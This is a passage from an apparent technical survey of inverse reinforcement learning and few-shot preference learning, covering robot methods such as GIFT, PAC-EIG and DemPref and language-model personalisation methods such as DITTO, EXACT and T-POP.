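In the last two rows, the robot reused the reward it had learned for the original box, though it had to practise again. Writing the reward as a program seems to help the robot recognise failure. When the researchers replaced the program with a neural network, the network tracked progress in successful attempts slightly better, but the correlation between its ranking of good and bad attempts and the true ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

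However, FLORA doesn't infer the whole goal. The learned program only adds a shaping bonus to the success signal, which leaves the best policy unchanged. If the success signal depends only on whether the mug reached its destination, the best policy may still carry it over the laptop, whatever the five demonstrations showed. FLORA is therefore stronger evidence that a few demonstrations can speed up practice than that they can reveal an unstated preference.

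*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) deals with objects that appear only after training. A language model compares the user's demonstrations with reference paths, such as the shortest ones, and describes the purpose behind the difference. If the user keeps coffee away from a laptop, the description might be "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics".

When a new object appears, the language model uses this description to match it to an object from training or mark it as irrelevant. For example, the robot could treat a tablet as a laptop and use its original reward function without retraining. FLEX generalises similarly after a spoken correction, whereas GIFT works from the demonstrations alone.

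Which objects count as similar depends on the user's purpose. If a user packs a paintbrush for an art class, modelling clay also belongs in the bag but a toothbrush doesn't, even though "toothbrush" is closer in wording to "paintbrush". In tests with more than 50 new objects, GIFT chose the better of two paths more often than methods that compared appearance, wording or a language model's general judgement. Its lead over the next best method was about 7% for carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill, and 20% for packing a bag and filling a drawer.

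Amin and colleagues note that the language model may describe the purpose too broadly or too narrowly, and that GIFT has no way to abstain under uncertainty.

### How much earlier data each method needs

| Method | Demonstrations of the new task | Data from related tasks | Main pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 5 in the houses | Demonstrations of about 1,000 tasks | None |
| BASIS | 1 to 100 to predict rewards, thousands to act well in the fruit task | Practice on 3 or 10 tasks with known rewards | None |
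| Rational Inverse Reasoning | 1 to 3 | None | Vision-language model, vision models |
| MPG | 2 to 25 | 600 or 2,000 demonstrations | None |
| FLORA | 5, plus 5 to 20 to start the policy | None | Language model, vision models |
| GIFT | 3 pairs of paths to infer the purpose | None | Language model |

At 48 seconds per demonstration, people would need 8 to 27 hours to record MPG's related demonstrations and 67 hours to record even five for each of MandRIL's 1,004 house tasks. In the experiments, scripts and planners generated most of this data, which is possible only when researchers already know how to solve the tasks.

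The methods that use no related tasks depend on far more data overall, because their language and vision models were trained on huge collections of text and images. Many applications reuse these models, so any one robot's share of the training effort is small. Rational Inverse Reasoning also relies on a planner with built-in skills for picking up, moving and placing objects, and it can't learn a goal that requires pouring until someone adds that skill.

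### When the user's goal is unusual

Suppose 99 out of 100 earlier users wanted the mug far from the laptop. The new user wants it close, perhaps because that is the only spot they can reach. The arm can go near the laptop or far from it, and β is 2, so each demonstration of the near path multiplies the odds of the correct goal, "stay near the laptop", by 7.4. The table shows the probability the learner assigns to that goal.

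| Share of earlier users with this goal | After 1 demonstration | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.88 | 0.998 | Above 0.999 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| None, with a prior of zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a prior of 1 in 100, the robot still takes the mug away from the laptop after two correct demonstrations. In general, the correct goal becomes the more likely of the two once the number of demonstrations exceeds

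log(prior odds against the goal) / log(factor per demonstration)

Less informative demonstrations make the delay longer. If each one multiplied the odds by only 1.7, as the first left-hand path did in the earlier scene, overcoming odds of 99 to 1 would take nine demonstrations.

This learner's arithmetic is correct. Someone who prefers the far path has a 12% chance of demonstrating the near one by accident, and many more people prefer the far path than the near one. Suppose 100 users each give one demonstration. A learner with equal priors infers whichever goal the demonstration suggests and gets about 12 users wrong. A learner with the accurate prior gets only one wrong, but it is always the person with the unusual goal. The second learner has a much higher average success rate, but that average doesn't show whose goal it gets wrong.

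The prior in the last row of the table is worse, because no number of demonstrations can raise a probability of zero. A learner can end up with such a prior by accident. BASIS keeps its features fixed, so it can't represent a goal that depends on something none of its practice tasks rewarded. Rational Inverse Reasoning can't select a program that its vision-language model never generates. More demonstrations can improve the programs it generates, but only if the model can produce the right one.

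None of the experiments above measures how many extra demonstrations a user with a rare goal needs because of the prior. The new tasks usually resembled the earlier ones. MandRIL performed well with unseen objects, but the agent still had to reach one object and avoid two others. BASIS had to infer a new mixture of familiar fruit preferences.

The clearest measurement of harm from prior knowledge comes from Xu and colleagues' 2019 house experiments, where the fine-tuned shared reward did about 10 points worse than learning from scratch at moving an object in a new house. But these were ordinary tasks, and the cause was a poor way of using earlier data, so the result doesn't show how a well-trained prior would perform for an unusual user.

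The two-dimensional tasks in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* are closer to unusual goals. One rule was to move the circles to the top right if there was a triangle, and otherwise to move the boxes there. Zandonati and colleagues found that without planner feedback, the vision-language model rarely proposed plausible explanations for the tasks with complex rules. Success was also much lower than on the simpler tasks. But the rules were both unusual and complicated, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the prior.

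Researchers could train a robot mostly on users who want the mug away from the laptop, then count how many demonstrations it needs from someone who wants it close. Repeating the test without the earlier users would show how many extra demonstrations the robot needs because of the prior it learned from them.

Until then, the earlier comparison with random choice can catch some of these errors. After two demonstrations of the near path, the learner with the 1-in-100 prior still gives "stay away from the laptop" a probability of 64%. But the two demonstrations are 18 times less likely under that goal than under random choice, so the learner has good reason to ask the user before moving the mug. If the user's path suits both goals, though, the comparison won't reveal an error, and the prior determines which goal the learner favors.

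## Choosing demonstrations and knowing when to stop

A user can often prevent this ambiguity by choosing a path that suits only one goal. In the scene with three paths, going left or right would protect the laptop in the middle of the table. A user who wants the mug near the person on the left would also go left, so the learner can infer more when a user goes right. The learner can help too by asking for demonstrations in scenes where the remaining goals lead to different paths.

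### Showing a task and doing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, compared people who were simply doing a task with people who were showing it to someone else. In their model, a person who is showing a task imagines a learner who thinks they are only doing it. They then favour the paths from which that learner would infer the right goal:

P_show(path | R) = P(R | path)^α / Σ P(R | path′)^α

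Here P(R | path) is the imagined learner's posterior for the true reward R, the sum covers every available path, and α sets how strongly the person favours the clearest one. The table applies the formula to the mug, with α and β both set to 2.

| Goal | Chance of left / right / short when doing | Chance of left / right / short when showing |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 0.47 / 0.47 / 0.06 | 0.20 / 0.79 / 0.01 |
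| Stay near the person | 0.79 / 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.90 / 0.07 / 0.03 |
| Take the short path | 0.11 / 0.11 / 0.79 | 0.01 / 0.03 / 0.96 |

Both groups in the experiments behaved roughly as the model predicts. In one experiment, 59 people moved to one of three goals on a grid. For the two goals where the route mattered, people who were showing their goal took the more revealing route in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task.

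In the other, 58 people crossed a grid with three colours of tile, each of which was either safe or lost them two points. People who were doing the task took efficient routes, while those demonstrating it visited more of the safe colours and revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for those doing it. Both groups won about the same number of points, but detours over safe tiles carried no penalty. People may be less willing to take a longer route when it has a downside, such as when they are carrying hot coffee.

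Ho and colleagues also gave these paths to an ordinary IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. It still inferred the rewards better from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it. In a follow-up, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues used human observers and told some of them that the demonstrator meant to teach. The observers learned more when the demonstrator meant to teach, and also when they believed that the demonstrator did.

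### When the learner expects to be taught

A learner that expects the user to be teaching can use the showing formula as its likelihood. If the user goes right, this learner's probability for "avoid the laptop" rises to 0.89, compared with 0.69 for an ordinary learner. The user could easily have gone left, so the learner treats going right as a deliberate signal.

The same reasoning misleads the learner if the user is only doing the task, not teaching. A user protecting the laptop then goes left about half the time. After one path to the left, the ordinary learner gives "stay near the person" a probability of 0.58, but the learner that expects teaching gives it 0.81, because a teacher protecting the laptop would probably have gone right. If the user goes left ten times out of habit, the odds in favour of the wrong goal reach 180 to 1 for the ordinary learner and more than 3 million to 1 for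 the learner that expects teaching.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. They ranked the four possible pairings by a shared payoff, such as how often the learner infers the right reward:

1. The user teaches and the learner expects it.
2. The user teaches and the learner doesn't expect it.
3. The user only does the task and the learner assumes so.
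4. The user only does the task and the learner expects teaching.

Each of the four pairings does at least as well as the next. A learner with the right model of the user does at least as well as one with the wrong model, so pairing 1 ranks at or above 2, and 3 ranks at or above 4. Teaching is supposed to help an ordinary learner, or at least not hurt it, so 2 ranks at or above 3.

Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on the paths from the coloured-tile experiment. A learner that expected teaching from people who were only doing the task did significantly worse than one that made the opposite mistake, as the proof predicts. Even when people were trying to teach, the learner that expected teaching did slightly worse than the ordinary one, though not significantly.

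One reason is that people vary. The teaching model described only 70% of the people in the showing group better than the doing model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the learner that expected teaching fell to 90% accuracy but was still more accurate than the ordinary learner, so real people must also differ from the model in other ways.

A more accurate model of people didn't help the learner. A model can predict behaviour better by improving only on paths that a single goal would produce, and the learner could already interpret those. On this evidence, a robot should assume by default that the user is only doing the task, and the user should still try to teach.

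### Pedagogical teachers and pragmatic learners

A learner can also get better at reading demonstrations without assuming that the user is teaching. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, tested this with two simulated robots that arrange three blocks. Suppose the red and green blocks are together and the blue one is further away. A teacher who wants blue next to green could move the blue block over, but it might end up near the red one too. Moving the green block to the blue one instead makes the goal clear.

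The *pedagogical* teacher learned to do this by earning an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its own movements. When one movement could serve two goals, it gave the same demonstration for both 9% of the time, compared with 64% for a naive teacher. The *pragmatic* learner earned a similar reward for recognising its own goals, which also made it better at recognising the teacher's. The table compares these robots with naive teachers and with *literal* learners, which had no such reward.

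| Teacher and learner | Inferred the right goal, 100 demonstrations per goal | Reached the goal | Inferred the right goal, 1,000 demonstrations per goal | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 31% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 50% | 63% | 80% | 95% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 85% | 97% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher, and it helped even when the teacher was naive. With 1,000 per goal, the differences were much smaller. But there were 35 goals, so even 100 per goal means 3,500 demonstrations, and with fewer than 100 per goal no teacher-learner pair mastered every goal. The teacher also told the learner after each demonstration whether it had inferred the right goal. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues therefore show that less data is needed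 when demonstrations are clear and the learner interprets them better, but not that a person could teach this way in a few minutes.

### Requesting the most informative demonstration

In *active IRL*, the learner chooses the situation and the user demonstrates what to do in it. The learner often chooses the situation with the highest *expected information gain*, which is its current uncertainty about the goal minus the uncertainty it expects to have after the demonstration. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely goals.

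After one left-hand path in the mug scene, the three goals have probabilities of 0.34, 0.58 and 0.08, which leaves 1.27 bits of uncertainty. Another demonstration in the same scene would remove 0.25 bits on average. If the person moved next to the laptop, a demonstration would remove 0.39 bits, because only the short path would keep the mug near them and the two leading goals would now favour different paths.

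Learning more about the goal doesn't always improve the robot's behaviour. A robot that already knows to go around the laptop doesn't need to learn exactly how bad it would be to go over it. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore introduces PAC-EIG, which targets information about the robot's own mistakes. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the aim is a policy whose loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

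1. The learner samples possible rewards from its posterior.
2. Under each one, it compares the action it would take in each state with every alternative. It records whether its own action is at least as good, slightly worse, or worse by at least ε(1 − γ). Losing less than that at every step adds up to a total loss below ε.
3. It simulates the demonstrations that the user might give from each possible starting state.
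4. It requests a demonstration from the state where it expects to learn most about the records in step 2.

The method comes with a limit on the number of requests. As long as no policy meets the target, there is some state where observing the user provides at least a minimum amount of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so it must eventually run out. Dividing that uncertainty, h, by the minimum gain shows that the expected number of requests is at most

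4h · A²(A − 1)³ · S / (δ · (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

for S states and A actions, where h is at most log 3 · S · A · (A − 1). Doubling the number of states quadruples the limit.

This is the first such guarantee for active IRL with a user who makes mistakes, but the number is far too large to plan with. For 100 states, four actions, a β of 4, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε and δ at 0.1, it comes to about 1.5 trillion. In an experiment on a 10-by-10 grid with a β of 4, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the robot expects to visit met the target with ε and δ at 0.1 within 50 single-action requests. The weighting mattered because the robot could start in only two places, so much of the grid was irrelevant. Without it, PAC-EIG did about as well as an earlier rule that selects the starting state with the highest value at risk. On an 8-by-8 grid where the robot could start anywhere,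 the new methods and that earlier rule also did about equally well.

One earlier method asks for demonstrations where the user's actions are hardest to predict. The experiments show that this plausible rule can fail completely. The test environment included a "jail" cell that no action could leave, so all actions there were equally good and a simulated user chose among them at random. The earlier method kept asking about the jail and learned nothing useful, while PAC-EIG learned an optimal policy within ten requests in all 16 runs. In the mug example, the earlier method could keep asking about a scene where the user doesn't mind whether the arm goes left or right.

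### Choosing environments so that the reward transfers

PAC-EIG chooses starting states within one environment, but some goals look the same from every starting state. The first section's example had the laptop on the left and the person on the right. Using its closeness scores, the right-hand path beats the left-hand one by

0.6 × (person's weight − laptop's weight)

Demonstrations in that layout can therefore reveal only the difference between the two weights, which is 1 for both "avoid the laptop" and "stay near the person". When the laptop is next to the person, the right-hand path's advantage is 0.6 times the sum of the weights. That sum is −1 for the first goal and +1 for the second. Demonstrations in both layouts thus reveal the difference and the sum, which together determine both weights.

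Villin and colleagues developed a method that automatically chooses the environment for each demonstration from a fixed set. The learner estimates how much the expert's behaviour in each environment would change if the weights changed, and compares this with the information it already has about that change in the weights. It requests the next demonstration in the environment where the new information would be largest relative to the old.

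These estimates depend on the reward, which the learner doesn't know yet. The method first goes through the environments in turn, as a warm-up, then starts choosing actively once it has a rough estimate of the reward. The proof requires this warm-up, but nobody can calculate the required length in practice, so the researchers used a third of the demonstrations for it.

They tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations from ten training environments. The table shows the largest policy loss, multiplied by 100. The training environments in the first column all differed from each other by a similar amount, while some of those in the second were much more alike than others.

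| Method | Evenly varied training environments | Unevenly varied training environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in a single environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning in a single environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using several environments helped most when they were evenly varied, and choosing among them helped most when some were nearly redundant. With only one environment, inverse reinforcement learning did worse than behavioral cloning, so inferring a reward didn't help with transfer in that case.

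In another test with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The two-phase method caught up after about 60 demonstrations, so the warm-up, which the proof depends on, slowed learning. The active learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these mazes the simulated expert wandered evenly, which showed that no ordinary square was better than another.

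A person might find it odd to demonstrate an impossible task, and might not wander so evenly. Someone also has to supply environments that together reveal every part of the reward that matters elsewhere.

### Following demonstrations with comparisons

People can express some preferences more easily by comparing options than by demonstrating. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. More demonstrations of their own driving would not reveal this preference, but asking them to choose between two drives might.

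The drawback is that the answer to a two-option question carries at most one bit. Picking out one of the 242 mug preferences would take at least eight such questions, even with perfect answers, because seven can distinguish only 128 possibilities. A demonstration can carry much more information, since the user chooses one path out of a great many.

The researchers' method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to form an initial posterior and then refines it with comparisons. It chooses the question with the highest value of

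(robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (user's expected uncertainty about the answer)

An older approach chose the questions whose answers were hardest to predict. Two identical paths make an ideal question by that standard, because the robot can't predict which one the user will pick. The new formula subtracts the user's own uncertainty about the answer, which gives that question a value of zero. In a user study, people found the questions chosen by the new formula significantly easier to answer.

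Bıyık and colleagues proved that starting with demonstrations provides at least as much information as starting with questions. A demonstration is equally informative no matter when the user gives it, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. In simulation, starting with demonstrations had a small but consistent advantage.

One demonstration replaced many questions. The table shows how many comparisons the robot needed to infer the weights equally well.

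| Simulated task | After one demonstration | Without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

Using three demonstrations instead of one clearly helped in the landing task and early on in the driving task. With the robot arm, it slowed learning. The researchers attribute this to the poorer quality of the demonstrations, which made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

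Fifteen people then trained a real arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the robot did the task significantly better after the second method. They didn't find that method easier, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to prepare each comparison, or 11 minutes for all 15. Bıyık reports in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that learning from spoken or written comments can be almost twice as fast as learning from comparisons, because the user watches one path at a time instead of two.

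DemPref stops asking questions when even the best one would take more effort from the user than its information is worth. Someone has to decide how to score that effort, for example by how long an answer takes. The robot could still stop with a poor policy because answering takes too much effort, or keep asking about details that won't change what it does.

### Stopping when the estimated loss is small

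*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bases the decision on policy loss instead. It measures loss on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is acting at random:

loss = (best score − robot's score) / (best score − random policy's score)

The user picks a threshold, such as 0.3. After each demonstration, the robot calculates the 95% value at risk of this loss, as described earlier, and stops asking for more demonstrations once this value falls below the threshold.

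Five or six demonstrations were enough on a 5-by-5 grid with four features. Each was a single correct move from a random cell, which is far less data than a complete path. The researchers also tested the rule on larger problems: driving in traffic, landing a spacecraft, and steering around a pit of lava. About six complete paths were enough in the landing and lava tasks. The grid and driving tasks needed a correct action in roughly two thirds of all states, which would be impractical for a robot with many possible states.

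The researchers compared their rule with two simpler ones. The first, which stops when the robot's policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, often stopped too early because consecutive demonstrations can repeat the same information. The second, which sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the robot's policy matches them, was about as accurate as the researchers' rule but needed more demonstrations. Letting the robot choose the states for demonstrations, based on where its value at risk was highest, reduced the number needed by another 13% in the grid and driving tasks.

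Eleven people also tried the three rules with a threshold of 0.3.

| Rule | States demonstrated, grid / driving | User rating out of 5, grid / driving |
|---|---|---|
| Value at risk below the threshold | 22% / 25% | 4.3 / 4.2 |
| Policy stops changing | 45% / 69% | 3.5 / 3.0 |
| Policy matches reserved demonstrations | 64% / 60% | 4.0 / 4.0 |

The ratings didn't differ significantly, but the new rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations. It also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than it had in the simulations. The researchers suggest that people chose informative states rather than random ones, which would fit the experiments on showing and doing.

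### What makes the rule stop too early

The participants made mistakes in 14% of their grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving ones. In a separate simulation, the rule stopped too early less than 5% of the time as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were wrong. These results cover only occasional mistakes, not habitual ones.

As an earlier section showed, if a user who wants to protect the laptop always goes left out of habit, the value at risk can fail to reflect the danger of a route over the laptop. With an ordinary learner, this happens at the 95% level after six demonstrations, and the robot stops asking for more. A learner that expects the user to be teaching would stop after two.

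The rule also estimates an average over the starting states the robot knows about. If the laptop is in the way in only one of 50 starting states, a very bad route there may barely change the average. If the laptop never moves in the robot's model of the task, the estimate doesn't include the loss from moving it. The robot could reduce these risks by applying the threshold to each important scene separately and including the layouts it is likely to meet later.

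A missing feature is harder to deal with. The rule assumes the robot has the same features as the user. If the robot lacks one, the estimated loss can fall to nearly zero while the true loss stays high. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) define *teaching risk* as the potential loss from a policy that only looks optimal to a learner without the right features. They propose that the teacher reduce this risk by giving the learner new features. The robot can't calculate the risk on its own, because it doesn't know which features it lacks.

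## Language-model agents that learn from a few user examples

Missing features are less of a problem for a large language model than for a robot with a short list of measurements. The model can describe almost any property of an email, from its length to the warmth of its greeting, but it starts without information about which of those properties matter to a particular user.

Suppose a user asks for an email requesting feedback from their adviser. The request is clear, but it leaves open the style, such as whether to begin with "I hope this message finds you well". The user may prioritize a short email over one that includes all the background, and may make exceptions, such as a more formal tone for the head of department. The scope is also unclear, because the user may want to review a draft or may expect the agent to send the email.

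A demonstration can settle some of this. It may be a finished email, an edit to the model's draft, or a recording of the user doing a task on a computer.

An edit can reveal more than a finished text because it also shows what the user rejected. Suppose 90% of users who dislike a stock email greeting leave it out, whether they write from scratch or edit a draft that contains it. Users who don't mind the greeting leave it out half the time when writing from scratch, but delete it from a draft only 5% of the time. An email written from scratch without the greeting then raises the odds that the user dislikes it by a factor of 1.8, while deleting it from a draft raises them by a factor of 18.

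The text a user leaves unchanged in a draft is weaker evidence than the user's edits, because people often keep phrases they would never have written. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), 16 people wrote example emails and could edit or ignore drafts from GPT-4. They often changed nearly half of the text, and the rest may reflect GPT-4's habits as much as their own.

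### Putting examples in the prompt

The simplest method adds the user's texts to the prompt and tells the model to imitate them. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this with texts by 400 ordinary authors. Each model was given a summary of a text by one author and wrote its own version. It saw either five of that author's other texts or none. A classifier then picked the five most likely authors of the model's version. The table shows how often these included the person whose text was summarized, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model.

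| Kind of text | No examples | Five examples | Author's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Emails | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Blog posts | 20% | 44% | 96% |

Examples helped with every kind of text, but the imitations of blogs and forum posts were still far from the real ones. Scores for news were high even without examples, probably because journalists cover different subjects, so the classifier can recognise them by topic.

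Increasing the number of examples from two to ten made little difference. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar limit. The researchers tried up to 20 excerpts per author and got the best imitations with five. More texts by the same author should contain more evidence about their style, so the model may be failing to use the extra evidence. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that training on general human feedback gives models a default style too strong for a few examples to override.

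The choice of examples mattered more. When Wang and colleagues chose emails on the same topic as the new email, the average score for three models fell from 69% to 36%. They suggest that a narrow selection shows too little of the author's range. Five varied emails may therefore be better examples than the five most relevant ones.

### Training on the user's examples

DITTO, the method that Shaikh and colleagues developed, changes the model itself. It treats the user's examples as better than anything the model writes, and so generates its own comparisons:

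1. It briefly trains the model to reproduce the user's examples.
2. The updated model writes several new answers to the same requests.
3. DITTO pairs each answer with the user's example and trains the model to prefer the example.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, and also treats answers from later rounds as better than earlier ones.

With seven examples and ten answers to each request, one round produces 70 comparisons without further work from the user. DITTO's score in one test fell from 70% to 57% when the researchers generated answers only at the start instead of in each round.

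DITTO is also a form of inverse reinforcement learning, although it never produces a separate reward function. The trained model implies one:

r(x, y) = α · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + c(x)

Here x is the request, y is an answer, π is the trained model and π_ref is a fixed earlier version of it. The constant α controls how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref, and c(x) is the same for every answer to a request. If training makes one email four times as probable and leaves another's probability unchanged, the first email's reward is higher by α · log 4.

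The table compares DITTO with other methods by win rate, the share of comparisons with the other methods' outputs that a method won. GPT-4 judged which text was closer to the author's own for the first two columns, and the 16 participants judged emails written for them for the last.

| Method | Emails and blogs, 7 examples | News, 7 examples | Participants' emails, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples | 32% | 19% | 27% |
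| GPT-4 with examples in the prompt | 64% | 54% | 52% |
| GPT-4 with instructions the participant wrote | Not tested | Not tested | 47% |
| Mistral 7B trained only to copy the examples | 57% | 74% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B with DITTO | 72% | 83% | 69% |

DITTO's lead over GPT-4 with examples wasn't statistically significant for emails and blogs, but it was significant in the other two columns. All these models are old, so the results don't show how much DITTO would add to a current model that imitates examples better.

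Most of the benefit came from the first few examples. Compared with training on one example, the win rate was about 12% higher with three and 15% higher with seven. One of the researchers also labelled 500 comparisons between pairs of the original model's answers. Training on those comparisons worked less well than DITTO with four examples, because the answers were all so unlike the researcher's own writing that choosing the better of two gave little information about what a suitable email would look like.

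Because of the assumption behind DITTO, a model may learn to imitate any feature that distinguishes the user's texts from its own, including features unrelated to the user's goal. Training can also affect unrelated tasks. Some models trained with DITTO responded to programming requests with "I have no idea how to write code." Switching off the DITTO adjustment for such requests solved the problem, but then the system has to decide which requests the user's examples apply to.

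### Predicting the adjustment from three texts

DITTO took about 15 minutes to train on seven examples. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids training for each new author by using a second network to predict the adjustments to the language model. This network takes three of an author's research abstracts and outputs small changes to the model's weights. It was trained on data from 203 other authors, so here too, learning from a few examples per user depends on earlier training with many examples from other people.

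The researchers used Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, and measured style with a classifier that guessed each abstract's author. The classifier guessed correctly for 53% of real abstracts. It also guessed correctly for 31% of abstracts that the language model wrote without any information about the author, so more than half of its success could come from the topic alone.

Training one shared adjustment on all the authors and then adding three abstracts to the prompt raised the score to 50% but reduced writing quality. The network that predicted a separate adjustment for each author gave the best balance between style and quality, including for authors outside the training data.

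These results don't show that either method separated style from subject matter. When the model with the shared adjustment imitated an author while summarising someone else's paper, the classifier recognised the author only 0.3% of the time, slightly less than chance. Either the style didn't carry over to a new topic, or the classifier couldn't recognise it there.

### Writing down what the user prefers

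An agent can also turn examples into a written description of the user's preferences, such as "prefers short emails without a stock greeting", and add it to later prompts. Shaikh and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Gao and colleagues that infers such descriptions from users' edits. Users can read and correct a written description much more easily than adjusted model weights.

The model's description of what the user wants can still be wrong. A user who deletes the greeting from one email may dislike stock phrases, want shorter emails, or know the recipient well. A language model can easily write a convincing description of any of these. Another edit helps only if the three explanations predict different changes, as when the user shortens an email but keeps the greeting.

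Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, infer preferences from pairs of answers in which the user chose one and rejected the other. Their method has a fixed list of attributes, such as "concise", "formal" and "empathetic". It looks for the set of attributes A that maximises

log π(y₊ | x, A) − log π(y₋ | x, A)

where y₊ is the chosen answer and y₋ is the rejected one. Suppose adding "concise" to the prompt doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The score rises by log 4, so "concise" is a good explanation of the choice. The method adds attributes one at a time, up to a set number, always taking the one that raises the score most.

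EXACT stores these attributes with the original request. For a new request, it finds the most similar earlier request and uses the attributes stored with it, because people don't want the same style for everything. In one dataset, a user chose numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing text for advice on last-minute studying.

However, the rejected lasagne answer said that there were many great recipes and that it depended on personal preference, while the chosen one listed ingredients and instructions. The user may have wanted an actual recipe and not cared about the numbering. If so, the next cooking answer could have numbered steps for no good reason.

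Yu and colleagues report that EXACT predicted preferences and personalised text better than comparable methods on data from real people. But it can have the same missing-feature problem as the robot, because its attribute list may not cover something the user cares about, such as never mentioning a former colleague in an email.

### Adjusting the answer with a few comparisons

When a new user has no earlier texts to share, the agent can ask them to compare answers. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called USERALIGN, which starts from a pool of 20 answers written by the model. USERALIGN repeatedly asks the user to compare its current best guess with the answer that could beat it by the most, given what the user might still want. It stops when no answer could be better than its best guess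 by more than a set margin.

Even with perfect replies, picking out any one of 20 answers can take five questions, and allowing for mistakes makes the process much slower. USERALIGN describes each answer with a list of numbers and assumes the user's preference is a weighted sum of them. A cautious version rules out a set of weights only when there is strong evidence against it in the replies.

The cautious version can be slow to rule anything out. By the paper's formula, with 95% confidence and weights of the size used in the paper's illustration, it can't do so before about 24 replies if two numbers describe each answer. With 64 numbers, as in most of the text experiments, it needs about 450.

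USERALIGN assumes that the user never makes a mistake, so it immediately rules out any weights that conflict with a reply. One careless reply can therefore rule out the correct weights permanently. Pădurean and colleagues report that the method personalises text and images after a few comparisons, in tests with both simulated and real users. They measure success by how often the user prefers the selected answer to the model's default one.

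Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, use comparisons to guide the writing itself. Their method scores each possible next token, a word or part of a word, by

model's probability + ω · learned reward

where ω sets how much the user's preferences count. T-POP writes one answer that follows its current estimate of those preferences and another that also explores wording it is less sure about. The user picks one, and the method updates the reward before the next request.

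In the T-POP experiments, GPT-4o played users who wanted text that was creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. Three older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote the answers, and GPT-4o and a reward model judged them. T-POP scored higher than the unmodified models, prompts describing the preference, and earlier methods for adjusting text during generation. T-POP also improved with more comparisons. However, a real user could state any of those preferences in one word, so the experiments are better evidence that T-POP can make a model follow a preference than that it can discover one the user finds hard to describe.

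### Why earlier users need to differ

Data from earlier users can reduce what a new user has to show, as with the robots' meta-learned rewards. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies when such shared learning works. In the model, everyone's reward uses the same features, but each user i has their own weights:

Rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ · φ(x, y)

The agent has to learn both the shared features φ and the weights λᵢ from users' choices.

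Suppose emails differ only in brevity and formality, and every earlier user valued the two equally, some strongly and some weakly. Their choices depend only on the sum of the two features. An agent that has learned only this sum can write emails for those users, but not for a new user who wants short, informal emails, because that user's choices depend on the difference between the features. One earlier user who cared only about brevity would have let the agent separate the two features, even though a thousand more users who valued them equally would not.

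Kang proves that if users' weights vary in every direction that could change which answer is best, an agent can simply act on its current best estimate and its total loss will stay below a fixed limit, however many requests it handles. If the weights don't vary this way, the total loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of requests. Kang also proves that when an agent learns from stored comparisons, halving the permitted loss adds a fixed number of comparisons instead of multiplying the number needed.

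The theorem covers a fixed group of users who all provide data. Extending it to a new user is reasonable, since the agent would already have suitable features, but the agent would still have to learn that user's weights from their examples. Kang doesn't calculate how many examples that would take.

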